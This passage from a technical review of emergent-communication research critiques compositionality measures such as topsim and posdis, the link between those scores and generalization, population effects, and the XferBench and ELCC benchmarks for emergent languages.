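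The test did show that the symbols expressed comparisons between the target and the distractor. Swapping which of two noise inputs was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol in over 99% of pairs. The same picture can therefore get different messages depending on the distractor, contrary to topsim's assumption that each object has its own message.

Later studies vary what the agents see. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) controls the image-recognition network and uses sets of 128 images to try to keep agents from merely learning a fingerprint for each picture. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) systematically changes the agents' visual processing and relates the differences to the resulting languages.

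### Topsim and alignment between agents

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tested whether this drift affects topsim. Their agents distinguished everyday photographs using a fixed image-recognition network followed by a layer trained separately for each agent. The agents again became more aligned with each other and less aligned with the images. This happened in all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with three different image-recognition networks.

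Topsim correlated strongly (0.84) with the alignment between the two agents, but it is unclear which affects the other. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that regular messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's representations. They also warn that a change in topsim may come from alignment rather than from whatever the researchers meant to test.

They then added a penalty to the training loss:

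penalty = (1 − RSA_sender,receiver) + (1 − RSA_sender,image) + (1 − RSA_receiver,image)

The penalty stopped the drift and raised topsim, but did not change accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also didn't help on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The agents still performed above chance on noise, which fits the dog example's point that agents can succeed on noise even if their representations stay close to the images.

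The higher topsim is not surprising, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated it from the embeddings that the penalty pushed the agents to imitate. For example, four pictures might have embeddings 00, 01, 10 and 11, while the sender's representations of them have drifted to 00, 01, 11 and 10. If the sender spells out its representations, the result is language X, whose topsim is 1 against the representations but −0.5 against the embeddings. If a penalty pulls the representations back to the embeddings, the messages change and topsim against the embeddings also rises to 1, even though the sender still turns its representations into symbols by the same rule.

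Topsim on image embeddings therefore depends on both how closely the sender's representations follow the embeddings and how regularly its messages follow its representations, so either can cause a low score. Studies that use different image-recognition networks are especially hard to compare because the amount of drift also depends on the network. Drift was largest for CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions.

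A high topsim score on embeddings may not help with Winoground. Both pictures in a pair show a car and a tree, so their embeddings are likely to be similar, and topsim is higher when similar embeddings get similar messages. The agents in the main experiment also had at most two symbols per message, which makes it hard to express which object hit the other. The agents' failure is evidence against treating topsim as a measure of this ability, but it doesn't show that the penalty made no difference to the language.

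Bailey and colleagues recommend calculating topsim from the agents' own representations. That would give the drifted sender a score of 1, which is right for measuring how regularly it encodes what it perceives. But the score would not reveal the drift, and each sender would be scored against different representations. Reporting topsim against both the embeddings and the sender's representations, along with RSA, would show which of the two properties had changed.

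### Populations and learning speed

In human experiments, larger communities develop more systematic languages. Simulations with neural agents, including the large populations studied by Chaabouni and colleagues (2022), have not consistently reproduced this. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) attributes the discrepancy to the usual assumption that all agents in a population are alike. Varying only the number of agents did not produce the human pattern, but when the agents had different learning speeds, larger populations developed more stable and more structured languages.

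Population size alone is therefore not enough to describe an experiment. If one study has ten agents with the same learning speed and another has ten with different speeds, a difference in topsim between them may come from the speeds. A fair test of this effect has to vary the spread of speeds while keeping other properties of the population fixed, such as the relative speed of senders and receivers, which can affect the language by itself.

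Which agents play together also affects the language. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Michel and colleagues in which populations developed more compositional languages when the researchers partitioned the training of pairs to limit co-adaptation. In *From Grunts to Lexicons*, agents in one training condition always play with another member of the population, while in a second they sometimes play with themselves. Bailey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dagan and colleagues replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best ones. This raised success and topsim more than replacing agents at random, but it also changed the networks, so the gain can't be attributed to turnover alone.

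Adding agents can also mean dividing what is observed among more senders. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), each additional sender observes part of a scene and has its own channel. With three agents, all 20 seeds produced a language that met the study's standard for compositionality, whereas with two the outcome varied by seed. Control experiments indicated that neither a larger channel nor the timing of what each agent saw explained the difference. But dividing the description among several senders already encourages separate parts, so the result is weak evidence about populations of interchangeable agents who each describe the whole object.

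### Agents with different senses

Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, paired a sender given a sound, such as a dog barking, with a receiver given pictures. For comparison, they trained pairs in which both agents received sounds. The agents could exchange several messages, each made of binary symbols. The table shows the highest accuracy for each message length, and the receiver's uncertainty about the answer.

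| Symbols per message | Accuracy, sound to image | Accuracy, sound to sound | Uncertainty, sound to image | Uncertainty, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Giving the sender and receiver different senses seems to lower accuracy by 17 points when messages are five symbols long, but it does not lower accuracy when they are 30 symbols long, although the receiver remains less certain. A study that tests only one message length could therefore find a large effect or none. The accuracy of the sound-to-sound pairs also fell from 87% to 82% with longer messages, which suggests that differences of a few points are not meaningful.

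Pitzer and Mihai also flipped individual symbols to find out which ones carried meaning. For pictures of hearts, changing the last symbol from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to about 16%, the level of guessing. But the last symbol was consistently 0 for the other classes too, so it could not have distinguished hearts from them. The receiver probably failed because the altered message was unlike any in its training. Posdis would correctly exclude this symbol because it never changes.

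A sender trained with an image receiver reached only 9% accuracy when paired with a sound receiver from another pair. Brief further training raised accuracy to 53%, and longer training to 84%, while accuracy with the original partner fell from 83% to 71%. The difference in senses may not have caused the initial failure, since agents from separately trained pairs often fail to understand each other even when the pairs use the same senses. Cross-play between several sound-to-sound pairs would provide the missing baseline.

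### Agents that already know a human language

Large language models are a special case because they have learned from huge amounts of compositional text before the game begins. Bailey and colleagues argue that experiments with these models therefore can't show why a neural network would start to describe continuous input compositionally.

Language-model agents can show how an existing code changes through use. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two copies of Llama 3 70B play a referential game about 27 objects that varied in shape, color and number. The researchers randomly generated the agents' first words, such as "watopo" and "nafa", and listed 15 of them with their meanings in the prompt. After each interaction, the list changed to include the word the sender had just used.

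About 70% of the interactions succeeded in the first round and 75% in the later ones, not a significant increase. The study reports chance as 25%, but with one target and four distractors it would be 20%. Over four rounds, the words became more regular. In the most structured language, many words for two objects ended in "pepi" and many for three in "pitite". But the words often stopped distinguishing color, so two orange objects and two blue ones of the same shape could share the word "ginupepi". Words also grew longer, whereas in comparable human experiments they tend to get shorter.

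The published topsim values are z-scores, so they can't be compared with ordinary topsim values. Each is the number of standard deviations by which the correlation exceeds its average when words are randomly reassigned to meanings. The highest was 7.13. Z-scores depend heavily on the number of objects. For one-to-one codes that use every combination of symbols, with distances measured by Hamming distance, a perfect code has a z-score of about 5.2 with nine objects and 18 with 27, although its topsim is 1 in both cases.

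In a second experiment, each new generation of agents learned part of the previous generation's vocabulary. The words became easier to learn, but the share of distinct words in the final test fell from 71% to 52%. Topsim did not rise significantly over the generations, even though the researchers always passed on the vocabulary of the agent with the higher topsim, which would tend to raise it.

A language model's score can be compared with its score before the game, with the scores obtained by randomly reassigning its words, and with the scores of other models given the same objects, starting words and prompts. The prompts have a large effect. One model identified the right word for an object 97% of the time when it chose from a list, but produced it only 45% of the time when it had to complete the text, even though the prompt contained the answer.

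Comparing language models with people is reasonable if both play the same game, since both already know a language. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues had no directly comparable human data, and a person can't keep the whole vocabulary in view as the model does. A comparison with agents trained from scratch can show which agents end up with the more regular code, but not which game is better at producing one, because the language model may be reusing patterns from human language, while the other agents had to develop all their regularities during training.

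## Whether compositionality scores predict generalization

Ranking languages by topsim or posdis is useful only if the ranking predicts something that matters. Researchers usually expect agents with more compositional languages to do better on new combinations of attribute values. The evidence from trained agents is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different agents in different ways.

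### The size of the world

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues tested this expectation in a reconstruction game. They used objects with two to four attributes and four to 100 values per attribute, and combined these with many vocabulary sizes and message lengths. In most settings, they trained ten pairs of agents with different seeds. They held out a random 10% of the objects for testing and analyzed only pairs with a training accuracy above 99.9%.

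How well the agents generalized depended mainly on how many objects the world contained (rank correlation 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each (100 objects), accuracy on new objects was zero, even for smaller networks with less capacity to memorize. With two attributes of 100 values each (10,000 objects), accuracy was above 90%.

A larger world also provides more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 10,000 objects from worlds of three sizes and again used 90% of them for training.

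| Values per attribute | Share of the world sampled | Training examples per value (calculated) | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

They conclude that agents need to see each value in many different combinations. But with two attributes, every new combination for a value is also another example of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and repetition. Either way, a pair that fails in a small world may have failed because the world was small, so its accuracy should not count against its language when it is compared with pairs from a larger world.

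### Correlations within each setting

Topsim and bosdis tended to fall as the number of possible messages grew. To keep this from distorting the results, Chaabouni and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each combination of world and channel. At least one of the three measures (topsim, posdis and bosdis) correlated significantly with accuracy on new objects in only 4 of 141 settings. They used a 1% threshold, so three independent measures would produce about four such settings by chance.

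However, these tests could easily miss a real relationship. With ten runs, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach the 1% threshold only about one time in ten. If the correlation were that strong in every setting, each measure should still have been significant in about a dozen settings, but none was significant in more than three. A strong general correlation is therefore unlikely, but the tests could have missed a weak one. There is also little variation for a score to predict in settings where nearly all the pairs generalize almost perfectly, or none do.

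Compositionality scores can be only loosely related to generalization. In one setting with many successful runs, languages with an accuracy above 98% had topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64 and posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72. One language exceeded 99% accuracy with a posdis of only 0.05. Each of its three message positions carried about as much information about one attribute as about the other. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in any single position between messages, the receiver got both attributes right at most 8% of the time.

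High scores were more informative than low ones, at least for posdis. Across all settings, 90% of languages with a posdis above 0.5 had an accuracy above 80%, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the kind of compositionality posdis measures is sufficient for generalization but not necessary. The topsim figure pools large worlds with small ones, in which agents rarely generalize. If topsim scores above 0.5 are more common in small worlds, the 11% partly reflects world size.

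### New receivers

Compositional languages had a clearer advantage when new receivers had to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues took sender-receiver pairs that had reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects, froze the senders and trained new receivers from scratch. The new receivers used either the original receiver's recurrent architecture, a recurrent network a tenth as wide, or a feed-forward network, which reads the whole message at once. The table shows rank correlations for messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100.

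| New receiver | Topsim and learning speed | Topsim and accuracy on new objects | Posdis and learning speed | Posdis and accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Smaller recurrent network | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The correlations were similar for many other channels but weaker for the longest messages. The published averages over 12 channels are somewhat too high because they leave out channels without a significant correlation. For example, the average correlation of 0.42 between posdis and the smaller recurrent network's accuracy covers only nine of the 12 channels.

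All these languages had worked well for their original receivers, which learned while the language was still forming and could adjust to its peculiarities. A new receiver has to learn the language after it has formed. So studies that test the original pair and studies that test a new receiver can reach opposite conclusions about the same languages.

### Codes built by hand

Languages that differ in topsim usually differ in other ways too, so these correlations don't prove that compositionality itself makes a language easier to learn. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, therefore wrote the languages themselves and trained only receivers. Their objects had two attributes, i₁ and i₂, with 31 values each. The compositional code simply states the two values. The entangled code states their difference and their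 sum, starting again from zero after 30:

m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31

m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31

An object with values 3 and 4 becomes "3, 4" in the first code and "30, 7" in the second. Neither symbol of the entangled message alone gives any information about either value, but together they determine both.

Each receiver had to report either the two original values, their difference and sum, or two other numbers calculated from both values. The table shows results for LSTM receivers, averaged over 20 seeds. Learning time is the number of passes through the training data needed to reach perfect training accuracy.

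| Task | Compositional code, learning time | Compositional code, new objects | Entangled code, learning time | Entangled code, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5.3 | 97% | 20.1 | 8% |
| Difference and sum | 20.1 | 6% | 5.5 | 97% |
| Two other numbers | 30.0 | 0% | 26.6 | 0% |

In this study, the compositional code did far better on the ordinary task of reporting the original values, although people sometimes cite the study as showing that non-compositional codes are just as easy to learn and generalize just as well. In the third task, the codes tied because receivers generalized from neither.

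The entangled code won only when the receiver had to report the difference and the sum, and it has one symbol for each. With Hamming distance for both messages and values, its topsim is −0.07 against the original values but 1 against the difference and the sum. In both tasks that had a winner, the better code would have scored higher if topsim had been calculated against what the receiver had to report. So the results are a stronger argument against scoring a language without regard to its task than against compositionality itself.

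In a second experiment, both kinds of code worked equally well. The sender described points inside a circle by their horizontal and vertical coordinates or by coordinates on a grid rotated by 45 degrees. The receiver always had to report the original coordinates, so each symbol of the rotated code carried information about both answers. The receivers' errors still fell almost equally fast with the two codes. The last layer of a receiver's network calculates weighted sums, and it can learn a rotation as easily as it can learn to copy.

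Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that the same could happen in games with image embeddings, which are also continuous. Agents in those games may gain little by matching their symbols to the attributes a researcher would choose.

### Natural images and many candidates

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) examined the link between topsim and generalization in a much harder game. The agents received embeddings of 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet and 200,000 photographs of faces from CelebA. Messages had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages. The receiver chose among up to 1,024 candidates, while most studies at the time used fewer than 20.

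Ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable at this scale. Average training accuracy fell from 98.9% with 20 candidates to 76.0% with 1,024, and varied widely between seeds. The researchers then penalized the KL divergence between the sender's symbol probabilities and those of a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. With this penalty, accuracy was 99.8% for 20 candidates and 98.3% for 1,024.

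Here too, an easy test would not have revealed the differences between the languages. With 16 candidates in the test, accuracy on new ImageNet photographs was above 99.7% however many candidates the agents had trained with. With 1,024 candidates in the test, accuracy was 87% for agents trained with 64 candidates, 93% for those trained with 256 and 96% for those trained with 1,024.

The next table shows results for faces. The researchers calculated topsim once from the image embeddings and once from 40 labeled attributes, such as glasses or blond hair. The last two columns show the accuracy of new receivers.

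| Candidates in training | Accuracy on new images | Topsim, embeddings | Topsim, attributes | New receiver picks the image | New receiver names the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 56.3% | 15.5% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 66.5% | 23.1% |
| 256 | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0.12 | 76.6% | 33.7% |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 83.6% | 44.0% |

Accuracy rose by more than 14 points, but topographic similarity (topsim) hardly changed. Its rank correlation with generalization accuracy was 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for faces, and neither was significant. The correlation was not significant with the labeled attributes either.

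Chaabouni and colleagues offer several explanations. The agents may describe features that nobody labeled, such as the shape of a forehead. The distances behind topsim may not suit realistic images. With so many spare messages, the agents may also use synonyms, which topsim penalizes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one could be right.

### Learning a new task from the same messages

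As an alternative, Chaabouni and colleagues proposed ease and transfer learning (ETL), which measures how quickly and how well new receivers can use a finished language for a different task. They froze the trained senders, recorded the most probable message for each image, and trained new receivers on those messages for 10,000 steps. The receivers had to pick the image from a harder set of candidates, name the person or object, recognize the labeled attributes, or redraw the image. The redrawn faces suggest that the messages conveyed sex, makeup and hair color fairly well, but not whether the person was smiling.

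ETL doesn't depend on a distance between messages, and picking or redrawing an image requires no labels. ETL's correlation with generalization accuracy was above 0.90 for every task with faces.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks because it covers agents trained with different numbers of candidates, and those trained with more did better on everything. On the image-picking task, the published averages and standard errors imply that the gaps between the four training conditions alone would produce a correlation close to 0.9, even if ETL could not predict which of two pairs of agents trained the same way would generalize better. The 2020 study used a stricter test, looking for correlations within each setting. Still, ETL detected the large differences between conditions, which topsim did not.

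ETL also takes more compute, because it requires training several new networks for each language. Its results depend on which networks and tasks the researcher picks. Another transfer test, which trains a model on an emergent language and then on human languages, has the same drawback.

Agents can also generalize well to one kind of new input and badly to another. When agents trained on ImageNet were tested on faces without further training, their average accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs of agents that differed by 0.23 points on ImageNet scored 28% and 68% on faces. Accuracy on new ImageNet photographs could not have predicted that gap, so it is an incomplete standard for judging topsim or any other score.

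### Populations, imitation and voting

The same study tested whether larger populations develop languages that generalize better. In each training step, the researchers formed random pairs from 1, 10 or 50 senders and an equal number of receivers. They compared the populations with the best of ten separately trained pairs as well as with the average pair, because training ten pairs and keeping the best takes about as much computation as training a population of ten.

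| Training | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| 50 pairs, imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Increasing population size alone gave no consistent benefit. Imitation helped more. At regular intervals, the researchers picked the most successful of several randomly chosen senders and trained the others to copy its messages. They also used voting, only in the test, which pooled the receivers' probabilities into a single choice. Voting raised accuracy slightly without changing the messages, so that part of the gain is a scoring artifact when comparing languages.

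### Two correlations credited to one paper

Cheng and colleagues cite the 2022 study by Rita and colleagues for a rank correlation of 0.83 between topsim and generalization, while Bailey and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the two correlate poorly.

In the study's two experiments, the correlation was strong in the reconstruction game with symbolic objects and poor in the referential games with photographs. The table shows rank correlations calculated from the published average for each way of training the receiver.

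| Game | Ways of training compared | Accuracy on new objects | Topsim | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic objects, six attributes | 7 | 58–95% | 0.22–0.42 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, about 12,700 training photographs | 5 | 51–64% | 0.15–0.21 | 0.10 |
| Faces, about 2,100 training photographs | 5 | 39–69% | 0.28–0.32 | −0.41 |

With only five averages each, the two image results can't be distinguished from no correlation at all.

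The figure of 0.83 apparently comes from Cheng and colleagues' own agents, since their appendix reports this value for the 30 pairs they trained on symbolic objects. The appendix text gives 0.83 as the rank correlation and 0.81 as the Pearson correlation, but a table there swaps the two. The correlation is high either way, and it doesn't merely reflect how well each pair had learned its task. After controlling for accuracy on familiar kinds of objects, the partial correlation, calculated from the other correlations they report, is still about 0.74.

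In the same 30 languages, bosdis also predicted generalization (0.74), but posdis (0.29) and context independence (0.23) predicted it only weakly. In the 2020 experiments, a high posdis had been the most reliable sign that a language would generalize. The best predictor in one world and channel can therefore be a poor one in another.

Rita and colleagues also explain why the 2020 study might have missed a correlation. Standard training produced languages within a narrow range of topsim and accuracy, while the correlation appeared across the much wider range produced by varying the receiver's training. Unlike the 2020 study, Rita and colleagues always measured generalization with a newly trained receiver. When the 2020 study did so, it too found correlations of about 0.8.

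### Compositionality that the scores miss

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, dispute the claim that agents can generalize well without a compositional language. As Bailey and colleagues summarize the results, agents in some simple referential games did well on held-out combinations only when their language had high posdis and topsim, but high scores did not guarantee success. Compositionality was necessary but not sufficient for generalization in these games, the reverse of the 2020 conclusion.

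The two results can both be right if the tests differed in difficulty. Holding out a random 10% of the combinations in a world with 100 values per attribute leaves each value paired with about 90 others in training. A receiver may be able to fill such small gaps without a separate symbol for each value. This is harder when the held-out combinations are further from the training data. Cheng and colleagues side with Auersperger and Pecina, arguing that compositionality does predict generalization when the dataset is large enough.

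Bailey and colleagues describe a different objection. Conklin and Smith argued in 2023 that synonyms, homonyms and free word order lower the usual compositionality scores, so a language that generalizes despite a low score may still be compositional.

This could explain many middling scores, but it doesn't fit the language from the 2020 study with a posdis of 0.05. If free word order had caused the low score, the receiver should have coped when the researchers rearranged the symbols within each message, but it almost never got both attributes right. Synonyms alone would have left each position tied to one attribute. The meaning of each symbol may depend on its neighbors, or the language may follow a regular rule like that of the entangled code. Whether such a language counts as compositional depends on the definition.

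### Keeping topsim or replacing it

Bailey and colleagues know these results and still recommend in 2026 that researchers adopt topsim and generalization accuracy as the standard measures. They do so mainly because these are the only measures they reviewed that have proved usable when nobody knows which concepts the agents are communicating about. They also propose a family of topsim scores, including a version that could compare only which symbols two messages share, regardless of order.

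Chaabouni and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the field needs a different metric for natural images. Kharitonov and Baroni went further and suggested that researchers should perhaps give up compositionality as a goal and focus on the properties they want, such as fast learning and generalization.

A family of scores would address Conklin and Smith's objection, but if researchers can report whichever version is highest, scores will rise without any change in the languages. The choice of version can matter a lot, since languages P and F showed that ignoring order can reverse a ranking. Researchers would have to choose the version in advance, or report all of them along with the scores of randomly reassigned messages. New distances between messages also can't help if the agents use different attributes from the researcher's. Taking the meanings from the agents' own representations, as Bailey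 and colleagues recommend, might help, but researchers still need to test whether that version of topsim predicts generalization any better in the large image games.

Topsim is most worth keeping in symbolic worlds where the receiver has to report each attribute. There, it predicts how fast new receivers learn and, across a wide enough range of languages, how well they generalize. But anyone who only wants to know how well a pair generalizes can test that directly, which takes less compute than training new receivers. Topsim is more useful for investigating why one language generalizes better than another, because it describes the structure of the messages, which neither accuracy nor ETL does. With natural images, the evidence so far gives little reason to rank languages by topsim, and tests with new receivers and new tasks are better.

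## Common benchmarks, corpora and software

Researchers can use tests with new receivers or new tasks to compare languages from different studies only if every study uses the same test. A benchmark fixes the data, the networks and the scoring in advance. The main benchmark for emergent languages measures how much the messages help a network learn human languages, a task outside the original game.

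### Corpus transfer

The method behind it, corpus transfer, comes from *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents on a referential game with 2.8 million photographs, then had the sender describe the photographs to produce a large corpus of messages. They trained a language model, a network that predicts the next word in a text, first on this corpus and then on a small amount of Wikipedia text in one of ten human languages (2 million tokens, which are words or word pieces).

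A language model with a perplexity of 200 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 200 equally likely ones. Pretraining on just 2 million symbols of emergent language lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6%, compared with training on the human language alone.

At that size, the emergent corpus even helped more than the same amount of Spanish. But increasing the corpus to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by only another 2.4% with the emergent language, compared with 23.8% with Spanish. Which language looks better can therefore depend on corpus size, so a benchmark has to keep that size fixed.

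Yao and colleagues also altered the corpus to find out where the benefit came from. The table shows perplexity after pretraining on 15 million tokens.

| Pretraining corpus | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from a trained sender | 198 | 375 |
| Same messages, symbols shuffled within each | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from senders trained on random numbers instead of images | 245 | 489 |
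| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Shuffling the symbols preserved 81% of the benefit for Romanian and 89% for Hebrew, so most of the benefit came from how often symbols occur and which ones occur together, rather than from their order.

The researchers then looked for measures that predict transfer but take less compute. They calculated each measure at ten points during each of 20 training runs and correlated it with how well the messages prepared a model for the human language. One was a translation score, based on how well a network learns to turn messages into English captions of the same images.

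| Measure | Correlation, Romanian | Correlation, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Translation score | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on new images | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Topsim | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The first two correlations partly reflect training progress, because a sender that has barely started training does badly on everything. They therefore don't show how well either measure would rank the languages of fully trained senders. Topsim had the same advantage but was still not predictive. In one set-up, it peaked after about 300 training steps and then fell, while transfer stayed high. Accuracy was only about 50% at that point, probably because the receiver was lagging behind the sender. Yao and colleagues consider accuracy an unreliable measure of corpus quality because only the sender produces the corpus.

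### XferBench

The translation score works only for games with captioned images. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, therefore turned corpus transfer into a benchmark that needs nothing but a file of messages. It has five steps:

1. Start with an untrained language model of 65 million parameters.
2. Train it on 15 million symbols of the emergent language. The program repeats smaller corpora and cuts larger ones to this size.
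3. Reset the parts of the model that represent individual symbols, because the human languages use different ones.
4. Train a separate copy of the model on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of ten languages: Basque, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Persian, Romanian and Urdu.
5. Measure each copy's cross-entropy on new text in its language, and average the ten results.

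Cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower scores are better. A score of 5.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 180, and 5.5 to about 245. The whole procedure takes about six hours on one graphics card.

For comparison, Boldt and Mortensen also ran the benchmark on seven human languages, two artificial languages and random symbols, and tested a model without pretraining. The artificial languages consisted of nested brackets, in which every opening symbol has a matching closing symbol later. The table shows 12 of the 17 results.

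| Pretraining corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| Mandarin (best human language) | 5.18 |
| French | 5.22 |
| Hindi (worst human language) | 5.25 |
| Referential game, large | 5.30 |
| Brackets with the symbol frequencies of a human language | 5.34 |
| Reconstruction game, large | 5.36 |
| Referential game with photographs (Yao and colleagues) | 5.36 |
| Referential game, small | 5.37 |
| Game with sets of bird photographs | 5.37 |
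| Game with sets of geometric shapes | 5.38 |
| No pretraining | 5.43 |
| Random symbols | 5.50 |

The ranking is plausible, with human languages at the top and random symbols at the bottom. On a scale where no pretraining is 0 and Mandarin is 1, the best emergent language scores 0.52 and the others score between 0.20 and 0.28.

The reasons for the differences between emergent languages are less clear. The large referential game had 12 attributes with eight values each, a vocabulary of 100 symbols and messages of up to 30 symbols. The small one had four attributes with four values each, a vocabulary of six symbols and messages of up to ten. The small game's corpus is also listed as having only 700 symbols, so the benchmark would have repeated it more than 20,000 times. Any of these differences could explain the gap of 0.07.

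Boldt and Mortensen take the gap between the large referential and reconstruction games as evidence that the type of game matters. But the agents in the reconstruction game had barely learned to play it, getting 24% of attributes right against 13% by chance, while the agents in the referential game succeeded in over 95% of rounds. The comparison therefore can't show which type of game produces better languages.

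The researchers also tested whether the benchmark predicts performance on a more practical task, translating English into French. Across all 17 corpora, its correlation with translation quality was between −0.75 and −0.84, depending on how they trained the translation model. (A negative correlation is the desired result, since lower benchmark scores are better.)

Much of this correlation probably reflects the wide gaps between human, emergent and random text. Five of the six emergent languages had almost the same XferBench score (5.36 to 5.38), but their translation scores ranged from 16.2 to 21.6 out of 100 in the set-up with the strongest correlation. XferBench is therefore more reliable for telling kinds of text apart than for ranking similar emergent languages.

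### The ELCC collection

A benchmark also needs languages to test, and getting them used to mean making other researchers' old code run again. Many researchers never released their code, and others didn't list the software versions or the commands needed to run the experiments. For *ELCC*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) got seven published systems running again and released 73 corpora, along with the code and a description of each system.

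Fifteen corpora come from basic referential and reconstruction games and 13 from referential games with images, including Mu and Goodman's games with sets and the large-scale game by Chaabouni and colleagues. Another 38 come from navigation games, in which one agent guides another to a goal. The last seven come from Werewolf, a party game in which players discuss and vote on who is secretly a werewolf.

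Anyone can now apply a new measure to all 73 corpora without training any agents. Boldt and Mortensen did so with XferBench and found that pretraining on most of the languages was slightly better than no pretraining and much worse than pretraining on human languages. The worst corpus came from a navigation game in which the sender mostly repeated the same two symbols, although the agents succeeded over 90% of the time. Corpora with higher entropy, meaning more varied symbols, scored better, but the agents' success didn't seem to predict the score.

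The collection also lets researchers re-evaluate older proposals. Mu and Goodman found that describing sets of objects leads to more systematic languages, but neither this nor larger populations appreciably changed the XferBench score.

Some score differences between the corpora may be artifacts, because the files differ in size and format. Half of them contain at most 110,000 symbols, so the benchmark repeats them at least 136 times. Generating more messages from the same sender might improve the score without any change in the language. In the navigation games, each line joins all the messages from one episode. Neighboring messages often describe nearly the same situation, which makes the text more repetitive.

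Two corpora from Yao and colleagues come from the same kind of game with photographs but use different sets of images. One has an entropy of 6.60 bits per symbol and the best score of all the emergent languages in the collection. The other has only 1.40 bits per symbol. Its file pads short messages with repeated end markers, which lowers the entropy, so part of the gap may come from the file format. The label "Yao+" refers to the low-entropy corpus in the XferBench paper and to the high-entropy one in a later paper by the same researchers.

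### Searching for the best settings

That later paper is *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the 2025 search for better game settings, which used XferBench to rate the languages. Boldt and Mortensen varied ten settings:

- **Game:** the numbers of attributes, values and distractors
- **Channel:** vocabulary size and message length
- **Networks:** the sizes of two kinds of layers
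- **Training:** learning rate, temperature and length of training

Trying every combination of just three values per setting would take about 59,000 runs, so a search program instead chose new settings based on which earlier ones had scored well. Over four searches with a total of 1,171 runs, the ranges of some settings were narrowed and others extended. Scoring each language on Danish alone saved time, and that score predicts the full score almost perfectly.

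Vocabulary size also appeared important, along with the learning rate. The best languages had around 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them, while only one of the systems in ELCC produced corpora with more than 70 different symbols. Longer messages, larger networks, more complex objects and longer training also seemed to help. The best run used objects with 11 attributes of six values each, 23 distractors, a vocabulary of 9,721 symbols and messages of 16 symbols. In a follow-up test, LSTM agents did much better than the GRU agents used in the main searches.

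These are recommendations for getting a good score, not measured effects of each setting, because the search changed many settings at once and concentrated on promising combinations. A programming mistake also gave the agents each attribute value as a plain number, such as 2, instead of the usual list of zeros and ones. This makes 2 look closer to 3 than to 6, so the best settings may differ for agents with the usual input.

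The three best languages from the last search scored better than all the earlier emergent languages in the comparison. They also scored better than Hindi, but far worse than Mandarin, Arabic and French.

Beating Hindi is less impressive than beating French or Mandarin, because the model saw much less Hindi content. The benchmark fixes the number of tokens, and the same text took 2.1 million tokens in Hindi, 900,000 in French and 470,000 in Mandarin. In an informal test, the researchers built the tokens from whole characters instead of bytes, the smaller units in which computers store text. Mandarin, French and Hindi then all scored 5.94 or 5.95, about as badly as Hindi had before. With that method, the best emergent languages might rival Mandarin and French too, without any change in the emergent languages themselves.

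XferBench scores from the 2024 and 2025 papers can't be combined, even though both papers use the same name for the benchmark. The full scores in the 2025 paper range from roughly 5.85 to 6.05, while random symbols scored 5.50 in the 2024 paper. Lower scores are better, so a reader who merged the two tables would conclude that French in 2025 was worse than random symbols in 2024.

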